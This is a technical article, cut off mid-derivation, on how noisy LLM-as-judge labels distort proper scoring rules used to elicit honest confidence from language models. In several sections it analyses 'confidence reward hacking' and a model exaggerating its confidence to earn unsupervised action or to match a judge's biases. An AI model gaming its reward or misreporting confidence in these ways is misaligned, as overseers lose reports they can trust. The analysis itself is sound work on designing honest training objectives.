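# Unbounded label noise in LLM-as-judge evaluation and the elicitation problems it leaves open

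## How a model is scored with another model as judge

In LLM-as-judge evaluation, one large language model grades the answers of another. This avoids the cost of human graders and works for answers that a simple program cannot grade. A program can check whether two numbers are equal, for example, but not whether two differently worded paragraphs make the same claim. Developers use the grades to rank models or to train them. Some of the grades are wrong. Statisticians call such errors label noise and have good tools for handling it when its size is known. The harder case is noise without a known limit, where the judge may do no better than chance, or worse, on some questions, and nobody knows which ones.

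The difficulty is greatest when the graded model also states how confident it is. To get honest statements, a developer needs a score under which the model does best by reporting what it believes. Designing such a score is called elicitation, and the classical results assume that someone eventually learns the truth.

The running example is a model that is asked which planet is closest to Earth, averaged over time. The model answers "Mercury", which is correct, though most people would say Venus, and adds that it is 70 per cent confident. This stated probability is the report, r = 0.7. The true label Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, so here Y = 1. A second model, the judge, reads the question and the answer and returns its own label Z, also 1 or 0. A formula S(r, Z) computes a score from the report and the judge's label. An evaluator averages the scores over many questions to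 compare models, or a training algorithm adjusts the model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

The probability p is the model's actual belief that its answer is correct. Elicitation is a problem because only the model has access to p. Once the model has said "Mercury", the answer is either right or wrong, so p describes the model's uncertainty rather than a fact about planets. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in a footnote and adds that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about a settled matter.

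### Scoring rules and the proof of honesty

A scoring rule is a function that takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number. Suppose for now that the outcome is the true label. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared error with a minus sign:

S(r, Y) = −(r − Y)²

The log score is ln r if the answer is correct and ln(1 − r) if it is wrong. The Brier and log scores are both written here as rewards, so higher is better; much of the literature reverses the signs and minimises. At r = 0.7, the Brier score is −0.09 for a correct answer and −0.49 for a wrong one, while the log score is about −0.36 or −1.20. The Brier score never falls below −1, but the log score for a wrong answer falls without limit as the model's reported confidence r approaches 1.

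A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief p, no report has a higher expected score than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. A rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of r, is proper but not strictly proper. It is useless for elicitation because a model loses nothing by claiming certainty. Some sensible-looking penalties are not proper at all. Under the distance penalty −|r − Y|, a model with p = 0.7 has an expected score of −0.42 if it reports 0.7 and −0.30 if it reports 1, so it scores better by exaggerating its confidence.

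For the Brier score, strict propriety takes two lines. The expected score of a report r, for a model that believes p, is

−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²
= −(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on r. The other term is zero at r = p and negative everywhere else, so reporting p honestly is the only best policy. The same is true for the log score, because its expected value, p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), rises until r reaches p and falls afterwards.

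The proof relies on two assumptions that are easy to miss. Its first line gives the outcome 1 a weight of p, which is valid only if the label is the truth, because p is a belief about the truth rather than the judge's verdict. The algebra then holds p fixed while r varies, which is valid only if the report doesn't affect the label. Both steps need a new justification when Z replaces Y. For example, if the judge's verdict follows the popular belief about Venus, then Z = 0 for "Mercury", and an honest report of 0.7 scores −0.49 instead of the −0.09 it would score against the true label.

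Propriety describes the best policy under a score, but training may not find that policy. A correct proof about the score is therefore necessary for the argument but does not guarantee an honest model. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first told a small model a risk threshold t, then gave it 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. An ideal reasoner would answer exactly when its confidence reached t. The trained model hardly responded to t, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers had no penalty.

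### From scoring rules to training objectives

The usual way to train a model to reason is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when the final answer matches a reference and 0 otherwise. Under that reward a guess is never worse than silence. Damani and colleagues add a Brier term, and call the result reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

R = Y − (r − Y)²

The Mercury answer at r = 0.7 earns 0.91, but would have earned −0.49 if it were wrong. An honest model expects a score of p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be correct.

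The Brier score alone lacks this second property. An honest model's expected score is −p(1 − p), which is as high at p = 0 as at p = 1, so a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero gets a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can arise on practical datasets. Their conditions for avoiding it limit the Brier term's weight to at most 1 relative to the correctness reward. Damani and colleagues had already shown that the log score does not qualify at any weight, because its penalty is unbounded and can outweigh any finite bonus for correctness.

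A second derivation of the same reward makes the choice of the Brier term look less arbitrary. Wu and colleagues imagine a user with risk threshold t, who acts on the answer if r is at least t and ignores it otherwise. The score is 1 if the user acts on a correct answer, −1 if the user acts on a wrong one, and 2t − 1 if the user ignores the answer. Averaging the score over all thresholds between 0 and 1, each equally likely, gives 2rY − r², which equals Y − (r − Y)² because Y is either 0 or 1. The calibration reward is thus the average score across users ranging from cautious to bold. *RL-ARC* (2026), which also draws on confidence expressed during the reasoning, likewise subtracts a Brier score from a correctness reward.

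Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, reach the stated confidence by ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. When a model writes "Confidence: 80%", it picks the number from a probability distribution over possible tokens. ConfTuner reads off the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each level i from 0 to N, and minimises

Σ qᵢ (Y − i/N)²

This loss is the Brier penalty averaged over the numbers the model might have written. It is linear in the probabilities qᵢ of writing each number, so it is lowest when all the probability is on the number nearest to the true chance of being correct. For example, a model that is right two times in three should write 67%.

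Both methods work well where their authors could check them. Damani and colleagues compared their reward with the plain correctness reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Accuracy was about the same, at 62.1 per cent with their reward and 63.0 per cent with the correctness reward. They also measured expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. It fell from 0.37 to 0.03 with their reward. Li and colleagues cut it from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model on questions also drawn from HotpotQA.

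### Where the judge's labels come in

Neither result depends on a judge for its training signal. Damani and colleagues computed Y by exact string match for HotpotQA and with a program that compares mathematical expressions for the mathematics problems. They found that checker errors could still destabilise training, so they kept only problems with numerical answers to reduce those errors. Li and colleagues also train against the ground-truth correctness of the answer. They object to an earlier method that used a model's judgment as a target for confidence, arguing that it introduces that model's bias.

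To see whether good calibration carried over to new subjects, Damani and colleagues tested the HotpotQA-trained models on six other datasets. On four of them (TriviaQA, SimpleQA, CommonsenseQA and GPQA), a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judged which answers were correct. The average Brier penalty over the six datasets was 0.21 with the calibration reward and 0.46 with the plain one. For the four judged datasets, the published figure is therefore an average of (r − Z)² in which Z is the judge's label instead of the true one.

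*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for ranking correct answers above wrong ones by confidence, so that a user can keep the top-ranked answers and send the rest to a person. It follows the same division, with string matching and the mathematics checker supplying the labels in training and the same small Llama model grading the factual and multiple-choice sets in evaluation. Two judges from other model families also regraded the out-of-domain answers, to guard against a single judge's systematic errors.

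The judge's task is easy in both papers because it sees the reference answer and only has to reply YES or NO to whether the model's answer agrees with it. If the reference answer is "Mercury", the judge can mark "Venus" wrong without knowing the answer itself. Luo and colleagues state that their method needs correctness that can be verified automatically, and that it does not cover open-ended writing. Tasks outside that scope often have no reference answer, so developers who want a calibration reward must get the label from another source.

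*LoVeC* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to stated confidence in long factual texts, and targets factuality because established evaluation pipelines exist for it. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that gives a log-score reward for each sentence, depending on whether the sentence "is judged to be factually correct". In Tan and colleagues' own general formula, the reward is f(r) if the function isCorrect returns 1, and g(r) if it returns 0. The theorems assume that isCorrect is accurate, but a programmer can use a language model as isCorrect without changing anything else.

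An older design builds a language model into the score. In *Elicitation GPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) score students' written peer reviews against an instructor's review. ChatGPT reduces each text to a list of points marked "agree", "disagree" or "not applicable", and a proper scoring rule compares the two lists. The text score is proper because the numerical rule is, but it encourages honest reporting only about the list the language model extracts, which matches the instructor's opinion only if the extraction is right. The same qualification applies to judges.

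### Kinds of judge error

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Let e0 be the chance that it passes a wrong answer, and e1 the chance that it fails a correct one. The discrimination

J = 1 − e0 − e1

is the chance of passing a correct answer minus the chance of passing a wrong one. Statisticians know it as Youden's index. A judge with e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.1 has J = 0.7. One that tosses a coin has J = 0, and so does one that passes everything. If J is negative, the judge is reversed and its verdict is evidence for the opposite.

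These rates can differ from one item to the next, and an average hides the differences. A judge without a reference answer might have J = 0.8 on 95 questions out of 100 and J = −0.8 on the other five, where it shares a popular mistake. Its average J is still high, at 0.72, even though on the Mercury question, one of the five, it rejects nearly every correct answer and accepts nearly every answer of "Venus".

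Noise is bounded if the error rates are known to keep J above some positive constant on every item. It is unbounded if no such limit is known, so J could be zero or negative on some items. The error rates themselves still cannot exceed 1. Whether noise is bounded depends on what the evaluator knows as well as on the judge's quality, so even an excellent judge produces unbounded noise for an evaluator who has no guarantee of that quality.

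Endogenous noise is judge error that depends on the report or the answer, so the party being scored can influence it. For example, a judge may be more lenient towards confident answers or be swayed by fluent writing. Damani and colleagues show their judge only the final answer because reasoning traces can add bias. This removes one route of influence, but the judge still has to see the answer. Endogenous noise can be small, and noise can be unbounded even when the party being scored has no influence over it.

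Terms for judge error vary. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses true-positive and false-positive rates, which are 1 − e1 and e0. Damani and colleagues use the term "verifier noise". Researchers who study noisy training data call error that varies with the item "instance-dependent".

### Estimating accuracy and eliciting belief

An evaluator may want a judge to estimate how often a model is right on average, or to produce a score that gives the model a reason to report its belief honestly on each question. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* addresses the first task. It models the judge's error rates explicitly and uses data to constrain them, which gives steadier estimates of a model's failure rate when human labels are scarce but introduces a small bias.

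A judge can be adequate for estimating a model's accuracy but bad for scoring its individual reports. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and the judge passes wrong answers at a rate of e0 = 0.3 and fails correct ones at a rate of e1 = 0.2. On average, the judge will pass 12 of the 40 wrong answers and fail 12 of the 60 correct ones. These errors cancel, so the measured accuracy is 60 per cent, the correct figure. Yet 24 of the 100 reports are scored against the wrong label. A model that can predict which 24, as it might when a question has a common wrong answer, can score better by shifting its reports towards the judge's verdict.

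Estimation and elicitation also differ in timing. An evaluator can correct an estimate after the answers are collected, by checking a sample of the labels and adjusting the total, but an incentive has to be right beforehand because it influences the reports. Computing a Brier score from a judge's labels is therefore an estimation problem while the score is only listed in a table of results, and becomes an elicitation problem once somebody trains a model on it.

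## What noise with a known limit does to a score, and how it is corrected

Suppose a developer trains a model on labels from a judge that mislabels wrong answers with probability e0 and correct answers with probability e1, whatever the question, the wording or the stated confidence. Real judges are less regular, but this simple case can be solved exactly. The solution gives how much a model gains by misreporting and a way for the evaluator to remove that gain.

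### The best report under fixed error rates

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty gave the outcome 1 a weight of p. When a judge supplies the outcome, the right weight is the chance that the judge passes the answer. This happens if the answer is correct and the judge does not fail it, or if the answer is wrong and the judge passes it by mistake:

q = p(1 − e1) + (1 − p)e0
= e0 + J·p

The rest of the proof is the same with q in place of p. The expected score is −(r − q)² − q(1 − q), so the best report is r = q. The same substitution works for every strictly proper rule, because the expected value of such a rule is highest at the true probability of whatever outcome it scores. The score is therefore still strictly proper for the judge's label, but it is not proper for the truth. The model can learn q without being given e0 or e1, because training on Z shows it how often the judge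 passes answers of a given kind.

Take a judge with e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.1, so that J = 0.7. A model that is certain its answer is correct does best by reporting 0.9, and one that is certain its answer is wrong does best by reporting 0.2. A belief of 0.5 becomes a report of 0.55. The model that believes "Mercury" with p = 0.7 should report 0.69, which is almost honest. The distortion is

q − p = e0(1 − p) − e1·p

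The shift in the best report falls from e0 at p = 0 to −e1 at p = 1. It is zero at p = e0/(e0 + e1), which is two thirds for this judge, and for any other belief the best report shifts towards that point. A limit on the error rates therefore also limits how far the best report can be from the truth.

When J is positive, q rises with p, so the noise also leaves the order of the reports unchanged, and a user who keeps only the top-ranked answers would keep the same ones. The calibration reward of Damani and colleagues also still favours the answer most likely to be correct. When the judge's label is used in the formula, the expected reward for reporting q is q² instead of p², and both rise with p. If J is zero, the best report is e0 for every answer and carries no information. If J is negative, the order reverses.

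Users who rely on the numbers themselves are worse off. Someone who acts only on answers with at least 95 per cent confidence would never act on this model's answers, because it never reports more than 90 per cent. Measuring calibration against the judge's labels does not reveal the problem, because the model that reports q then shows no calibration error. An honest model looks overconfident against those labels, because the judge passes only 90 per cent of the answers about which the model is rightly certain.

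### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows the error rates could convert each report of q back into (q − e0)/J. This works only if the model has learned to report q exactly. If training stopped early and the model still reports p, the conversion distorts an honest report. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, instead change the score so that p is the best report. They adapted the idea from machine-learning research on noisy labels.

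The aim is a new score φ(r, Z) that equals S(r, Y), the score against the truth, on average over the judge's errors. It must therefore satisfy two equations, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones:

(1 − e1)·φ(r, 1) + e1·φ(r, 0) = S(r, 1)
e0·φ(r, 1) + (1 − e0)·φ(r, 0) = S(r, 0)

They have a unique solution if (1 − e0)(1 − e1) − e0·e1, which simplifies to J, is not zero:

φ(r, 1) = [(1 − e0)·S(r, 1) − e1·S(r, 0)] / J
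φ(r, 0) = [(1 − e1)·S(r, 0) − e0·S(r, 1)] / J

Substituting the solution into the equation for correct answers confirms that it holds. The coefficients of S(r, 0) are −e1(1 − e1)/J and +e1(1 − e1)/J, which cancel. The coefficients of S(r, 1) add up to [(1 − e0)(1 − e1) − e0·e1]/J, which is 1. The equation for wrong answers works out in the same way. The expected value of φ therefore equals the expected value of S against the truth whether the answer is correct or wrong, and so also when the model is unsure which it is. This means p is again the only best report.

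For "Mercury" at r = 0.7, the Brier score against the truth is −0.09 if the answer is correct and −0.49 if it is wrong. With the judge above, the corrected score is about −0.033 for a pass and −0.604 for a fail. The judge passes a correct answer nine times in ten, so a correct answer's average score is 0.9 × (−0.033) + 0.1 × (−0.604), or −0.09, as required. The corrected score is higher than the plain Brier score for a pass and lower for a fail, which compensates for the judge's wrong verdicts.

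Liu and Chen call a score a "surrogate scoring rule" if its expected value is a strictly increasing function of the expected score against the truth. Such a score rewards honesty and ranks forecasters in the same order as scoring against the truth would. Their formula requires that e0 + e1 not equal 1, because at that value the judge's verdict is independent of the truth. A judge whose verdicts are negatively correlated with the truth is still usable if its error rates are known, because the formula also holds when e0 + e1 is greater than 1.

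The noise rates must be estimated. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a statistical method for certifying language models, estimates them from a small set of trusted labels, and Liu and Chen estimate them from how often several people's reports agree. A later section discusses each approach.

### What the correction costs

The corrected score can also be written as

φ(r, Z) = S(r, 0) + [(Z − e0)/J]·[S(r, 1) − S(r, 0)]

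The score against the truth has the same form, with Y in place of (Z − e0)/J. The correction thus replaces the unknown truth with an unbiased estimate of it. That estimate is noisy. It takes the values −e0/J and (1 − e0)/J, which are 1/J apart, whereas Y takes values that are 1 apart. For a fixed report, the variance of the corrected score is therefore

[S(r, 1) − S(r, 0)]²·q(1 − q) / J²

The variance formula in Liu and Chen simplifies to this expression. It has J squared in the denominator, although their text describes the variance as inversely proportional to J. The variance therefore grows much faster as the judge gets worse than it would under inverse proportionality. For a model with p = 0.7, the judge with J = 0.7 roughly doubles the variance of the score compared with scoring against the truth. A judge that errs 45 per cent of the time in both directions has J = 0.1 and multiplies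 the variance by about 119. At 49 per cent the factor is nearly 3,000, and the evaluator needs that many times as many questions for an equally precise average. At that error rate, a single report of 0.7 scores 20 points more after a pass than after a fail, whereas the original Brier score runs only from −1 to 0.

The evaluator can also restore honesty without dividing by J, by converting the report into a forecast of the verdict, e0 + J·r, and scoring that forecast against Z. The best forecast of the verdict is q, and e0 + J·r equals q exactly when r = p. This version stays within the range of the original score, but under the Brier score it reduces the expected penalty for a misreport from (r − p)² to J²(r − p)², which leaves one per cent of the incentive when J = 0.1. For the Brier score, the two corrections are the same up to a factor of J² and a term that does not depend on the report.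 The evaluator can have a strong incentive with a lot of noise or a weak incentive with less noise, and the ratio between them depends only on the judge.

Both corrections depend on the estimated rates. If the evaluator uses estimates ê0 and ê1, and Ĵ = 1 − ê0 − ê1 is positive, the best report is no longer p but

(q − ê0) / Ĵ

or the nearest number between 0 and 1 if this falls outside. Suppose the evaluator believes that e0 is 0.1 when it is really 0.2. The model that believes 0.7 then does best by reporting about 0.74, and one that is certain it is wrong should report 0.125. For the Brier score, a moderate error in the rates leads to a moderate error in the report.

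When the evaluator divides by J, the log score is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors in the estimated error rates. Suppose the judge errs 2 per cent of the time in both directions, the evaluator estimates e0 at 3 per cent, and the model's probability p is 0.001. The formula above then gives a negative number, and this one-point error in e0 makes the expected corrected log score rise without limit as the report approaches zero. Under the corrected Brier score, the same error only moves the best report from 0.001 to 0. Converting the report into a forecast of the verdict also prevents the unbounded reward, because the log score is never above zero for a forecast between 0 and 1.

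### How much honesty costs under different scores

If the evaluator makes no correction, every strictly proper score has the same best report, q. A perfect optimiser would misreport by the same amount under all of them. The scores differ in how much a model loses by staying honest, and so in how hard training pushes it towards the judge. Under the Brier score, honesty costs (q − p)² per question. Under the log score it costs

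q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chance of a pass and the model's belief.

Suppose that a model believes its answer has a probability p = 0.001 of being right, and that the judge flips 2 per cent of labels in each direction. The chance of a pass is q = 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.001, or about 0.021. Honestly reporting p instead of q raises the expected penalty by about 0.044 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm) under the log score and 0.0004 under the Brier score. Because the two scores use different scales, these increases are easier to compare as percentages of the lowest expected penalty any report can achieve. The increase is 43 per cent under the log score and 2 per cent under the Brier score.

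The gap widens as the belief becomes more extreme. At p = 0.000001, the loss from honest reporting is about 0.18 nats under the log score but still 0.0004 under the Brier score. The two scores differ little in the middle of the range. With p = 0.3 and the same judge, an honest report loses 0.00015 nats under the log score and 0.00006 under the Brier score. The log score is therefore weak only for confident reports, where a single wrong verdict can bring an unbounded penalty.

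Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show that the problem does not require a dataset full of extreme questions. They consider forecasts of future events, where a mistaken resolution plays the part of the judge's error. In their toy model the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each label flips with probability η, regardless of the question. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has an average log penalty of 1/2 + η. A more cautious forecaster "clamps" its reports, raising any probability below t to t and lowering any above 1 − t to 1 − t. Its average penalty is

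1/2 + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t)

The derivative with respect to t is zero at t = 2η/(1 + 2η). Clamping at this level reduces the loss by 2η − ln(1 + 2η), which is positive for every η between 0 and 1/2, so an honest forecaster always scores worse than one that avoids extreme probabilities this way.

With η = 0.02, the best clamp is at about 0.038 and saves 0.0008 nats per question. Reporting q on every question would save 0.0014, so clamping achieves a little over half of the possible gain. Both savings are small because few questions in this model have extreme probabilities. The saving on a dataset of mostly rare events would be closer to the 0.044 nats above. The assumed noise is realistic, since Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5 per cent for an automated system that resolves questions by searching the web. They do not try to design a better rule because, they say, it would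 depend on how the errors are distributed in each dataset. When the error rate is constant and known, the surrogate rule is one way to correct the score.

### Five proper scores as training rewards

A single formula explains why scores tolerate noise differently. When the label is 1 with probability q, a small increase in the report r changes the expected score at the rate (q − r)·w(r), where w is a positive weight that depends on the score. The cost of reporting p instead of q is therefore

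∫ (q − x)·w(x) dx, with x running from p to q

The Brier score has a constant weight of 2. The log score has w(x) = 1/[x(1 − x)], which grows without limit near 0 and 1. The beta family uses weights proportional to x^(α−1)·(1 − x)^(β−1). Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on probabilities near 1/8, and Beta(8,8) on those near 1/2.

The weights also determine how strongly a score rewards accuracy in each range of probabilities. A score with very little weight near zero tolerates noise there, but for the same reason it barely distinguishes a report of 0.001 from one of 0.02. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five scores to test how much the choice of weight matters in training, though they did not use noisy labels.

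The researchers trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events from July 2024 to January 2026, using 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing. The questions covered politics, economics, sport and other subjects, with horizons of 7 to 90 days. The model saw only articles published before a cutoff date. A separate resolver determined the outcome from later articles, without seeing the forecast or the reasoning, and the researchers dropped questions that it could not settle clearly. The model produced eight forecasts for each training question, and the algorithm made it more likely to produce those that scored above the group's average. The runs differed only in the reward, which was the log, Brier, spherical, Beta(2,8) or Beta(8,8) score, and each lasted 200 training steps. For a forecast probability r, the spherical score is r/√(r² + (1 − r)²) when the event happens and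 (1 − r)/√(r² + (1 − r)²) when it does not.

Two choices in this experiment are relevant to noise. Turtel and colleagues clamped all forecasts to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, which keeps the worst log score at about −6.9. They also left out the common step of dividing rewards by their spread within each group, because the division would change the incentives that a proper score creates.

The table gives their test results. The "Cost of honesty" column comes from applying the formulas above to p = 0.001 and a judge with a 2 per cent flip rate, not from the experiment. AUC is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not.

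| Training reward | Cost of honesty | Log score | Brier penalty | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.044 | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.0004 | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.0002 | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.0001 | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | below 10⁻¹² | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | – | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

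All five rewards improved the Brier penalty, and the differences between the four best were small. Beta(8,8), the score that noise at low probabilities affects least, produced the worst calibration. Fewer than 30 per cent of the events happened, so many forecasts fell in the range where Beta(8,8) has almost no weight. This result fits the argument about weights, but it comes from one training run on one model, and the Beta(8,8) model also wrote much longer answers than the others.

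The rewards led to similar overall accuracy but different kinds of error. Turtel and colleagues fitted a statistical model that divides the improvement into less bias, more information and less random variation. The Brier reward gained most through information, while the log reward led to the least random variation. This contrast persisted when they repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds, but the small differences in overall accuracy were less consistent.

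With clean labels, the log and Brier rewards performed about equally well, so choosing the Brier reward for its tolerance of noise would have sacrificed little performance here. The experiment cannot show whether the Brier reward would have done better with noisy labels. However, a mislabelled question does produce a much larger training signal under the log score. Suppose two forecasts for an event that did not happen are 0.001 and 0.02, and the label wrongly records that it did. Their log scores differ by 3.0, but their Brier scores differ by only 0.04. Under the log score, a few such cases could easily dominate an update that averages over many questions.

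### When a margin protects honesty

So far the noise has been fully known. Sometimes an evaluator knows only that it is small, and hopes that honesty survives because a lie costs more than the noise can pay. This can be made precise. For a fixed belief, replacing the truth with the judge's label adds

(q − p)·[S(r, 1) − S(r, 0)]

to the expected score of a report r. Under the Brier score, S(r, 1) − S(r, 0) is 2r − 1, so moving the report from p to r gains 2(q − p)(r − p) from the noise and loses (r − p)² against the truth. The loss is larger whenever r is more than 2|q − p| away from p. If the evaluator knows that both error rates are at most 2 per cent, then q is within 0.02 of p, and no misreport of more than four percentage points can pay.

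A small enough misreport in the right direction, however, always brings a net gain, because close to p the gain is proportional to the size of the misreport and the loss is proportional to its square. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) studies a related case, in which the model receives a bonus h(r) on top of a strictly proper score, and proves that, if h is smooth, the total is strictly proper only when h is constant. The proof uses the fact that the expected score has zero slope at the honest report, so any slope in the bonus there moves the best report.

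A bonus that starts at a threshold gives the clearest example. Suppose a developer lets a model act without supervision if it reports a probability of at least 0.9, and this freedom is worth 0.01 to the model on the scale of the Brier score. If the model's belief p is below 0.9, reporting 0.9 earns the bonus but worsens its expected score by (0.9 − p)². This loss is smaller than the bonus when p is between 0.8 and 0.9, so the model gains by exaggerating. When p is below 0.8, the loss is larger than the bonus, and the model does better to report p. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) makes the same comparison for a broader class of scores and payments, in which a party switches to another party's report once the extra payoff outweighs the fixed loss in score.

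Reporting its exact belief can still be a model's best strategy under noise if it can only give a limited set of reports. Suppose it must choose from 0, 10, 20 per cent and so on, and its belief p is one of these levels. The nearest false report is 0.1 away and, without noise, raises the expected Brier loss by 0.01. Noise can offset this by at most 0.2·|q − p|, where q is the probability that the judge gives a positive label, so honesty is best as long as q is less than 0.05 from p. A judge with error rates of at most 2 per cent keeps q within 0.02 of p. Coarse reports therefore protect against small noise, but they give less detailed information. The protection is incomplete for beliefs between two levels, because a small shift can change which level is nearest.

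### Lovén's certificate

Lovén (2026), in *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight*, calculates a numerical margin for honesty under a family of proper scores, with AI oversight as the motivating application. The family is called pseudospherical. For a yes-or-no event that happens, its members have the form

r^(β−1) / [r^β + (1 − r)^β]^((β−1)/β)

with a power β greater than 1 (Lovén uses the letter p). The ordinary spherical score is the case β = 2, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) also notes.

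In Lovén's model, an agent has a private type M, greater than 1, that measures how much better its information is than a public reference. The agent reports a type, the principal observes the outcome, and the score compares the report with the outcome. Honest reporting is best for every type and every β above 1, provided certain averages are finite and different types imply different distributions of outcomes. Lovén describes this result as classical. It follows from Hölder's inequality, and the loss from a small misreport is again proportional to the square of the misreport.

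The new result concerns a ratio R between two quantities in a specific geometric model. The agent claims a region of competence, and the outcome is a continuous measure of how well events align with that region. R compares a destabilising term, which depends on how steeply the score changes, with a stabilising term that reflects its curvature. It covers only "radial" misreports, in which the agent overstates or understates its precision in proportion. Lovén shows that R is at most 0.7324, which leaves a margin of at least 0.2676 below 1, for all types M under the following conditions:

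- The principal scores d independent directions, where d is 2, 3 or 4.
- The power β lies strictly between d and d + 1.

The ordinary spherical score, with β = 2, therefore lies just outside the certified range. For d = 5, the ratio stays below 1 up to β = 5.5718 and exceeds 1 from 5.5750. For d = 6 and d = 7, it exceeded 1 at every β Lovén sampled, and Lovén conjectures the same for all higher dimensions. Only the margin fails in those cases, so honest reporting remains optimal.

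The bound of 0.7324 is also not fully proven. It combines analytical bounds for very small and very large M with calculations at 510 grid points in between. Lovén uses sampled slopes to estimate how much R could change between grid points, and calls the certificate "semi-rigorous" because the numerical errors are not strictly bounded. The margin is wide enough that a stricter calculation would probably confirm the bound, and Lovén expects that calculation to be routine.

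A developer cannot use the ratio 0.2676 as an allowance for judge error. The theorem assumes that the principal observes the realised outcome, and its conditions include neither a judge nor error rates. Lovén also excludes agents that care about anything besides the score. The ratio and the score are in different units, so a developer cannot directly subtract the effect of a wrong label from the ratio.

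Lovén's margin concerns curvature, or how sharply the expected score bends away from its peak. Fixed noise adds a slope to the expected score at the honest report, which moves the peak by roughly that slope divided by the curvature. For a given slope, greater curvature reduces the shift but cannot eliminate it. Under the Brier score, the slope is 2(q − p) and the curvature is 2, so the peak moves by q − p, as found at the start. Guaranteeing near-honest reports therefore requires a limit on q − p as well as a well-curved score, and that limit can only come from knowledge of the judge's errors.

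## Why the judge's labels alone are not enough when its error has no limit

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct the score exactly. One who knows only that they are below some small limit can still keep the best report close to the model's belief. Without knowing the rates or a small limit on them, an evaluator can't do either, no matter how many of the judge's labels it collects.

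### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose a model believes with p = 0.9 that "Mercury" is correct, and the judge flips 10 per cent of labels in each direction, so e0 = e1 = 0.1. The judge passes the answer with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Now suppose that the model believes only p = 0.1, and the judge flips 90 per cent of labels. The probability of a pass is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

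Let φ(r, Z) be any score that depends on the report and the judge's label. Its expected value in both worlds is

0.82·φ(r, 1) + 0.18·φ(r, 0)

This is the same function of r in both worlds. If its only maximum is at 0.9, the score rewards honesty in the first world, but in the second it rewards a model that believes 0.1 for reporting 0.9. A function can't have its only maximum at both 0.9 and 0.1, so no score can reward honesty in both worlds. The proof covers the Brier score, the log score, the surrogate correction with any fixed rates, and any other scoring formula.

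Scoring many questions together doesn't help. For any set of beliefs and error rates, we can construct a second world by replacing each p with 1 − p, each e0 with 1 − e1 and each e1 with 1 − e0. Every probability of a pass stays the same. A model in the second world that reports one minus its belief on every question therefore produces the same reports and labels, with the same probabilities, as an honest model in the first. Any score based on those data has the same expected value for both models, so if honesty is the only best policy in the first world, inverting every belief is the only best policy in the second.

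Knowing that the judge is better than chance isn't enough. A judge that passes every correct answer and 80 per cent of wrong ones has J = 0.2. If a model is correct 10 per cent of the time (p = 0.1), this judge passes its answers with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, which is again 0.82.

Different kinds of extra knowledge narrow the possibilities by different amounts. If the evaluator knows both error rates, a pass probability of 0.82 corresponds to exactly one belief. If it knows only that the flip rate is the same in both directions and below one half, the belief could be anything from 0.82 to 1. If it knows only that neither rate exceeds 0.1, the belief lies between 0.80 and 0.91. Trusted labels also separate the two worlds quickly. The judge agrees with the truth nine times in ten in the first world and one time in ten in the second, so each agreement between the judge and a trusted label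 multiplies the odds in favour of the first world by nine, and three in a row multiply them by 729. The trusted labels must come from questions on which the judge errs at the same rate as on the rest.

Learning theorists use the same style of proof, which Diochnos (2026) calls the method of induced distributions in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. In an example based on a theorem by Kearns and Li, a learner must choose between two rules that disagree on only one kind of case, which makes up 10 per cent of the data. An adversary replaces about 9.1 per cent of the examples with instances of the disputed case that carry the wrong label. The disputed case then appears equally often with each label, so the data look the same whichever rule is true, and a larger sample does not help. This adversary is more powerful than a judge because it can replace questions as well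 as labels.

### Reversal under a misjudged error rate

The surrogate correction needs values for e0 and e1, and a bad guess can turn the incentive around. Suppose the evaluator corrects for 10 per cent flips when the judge really flips 60 per cent. The probability of a pass is then 0.6 − 0.2p, and the best report is

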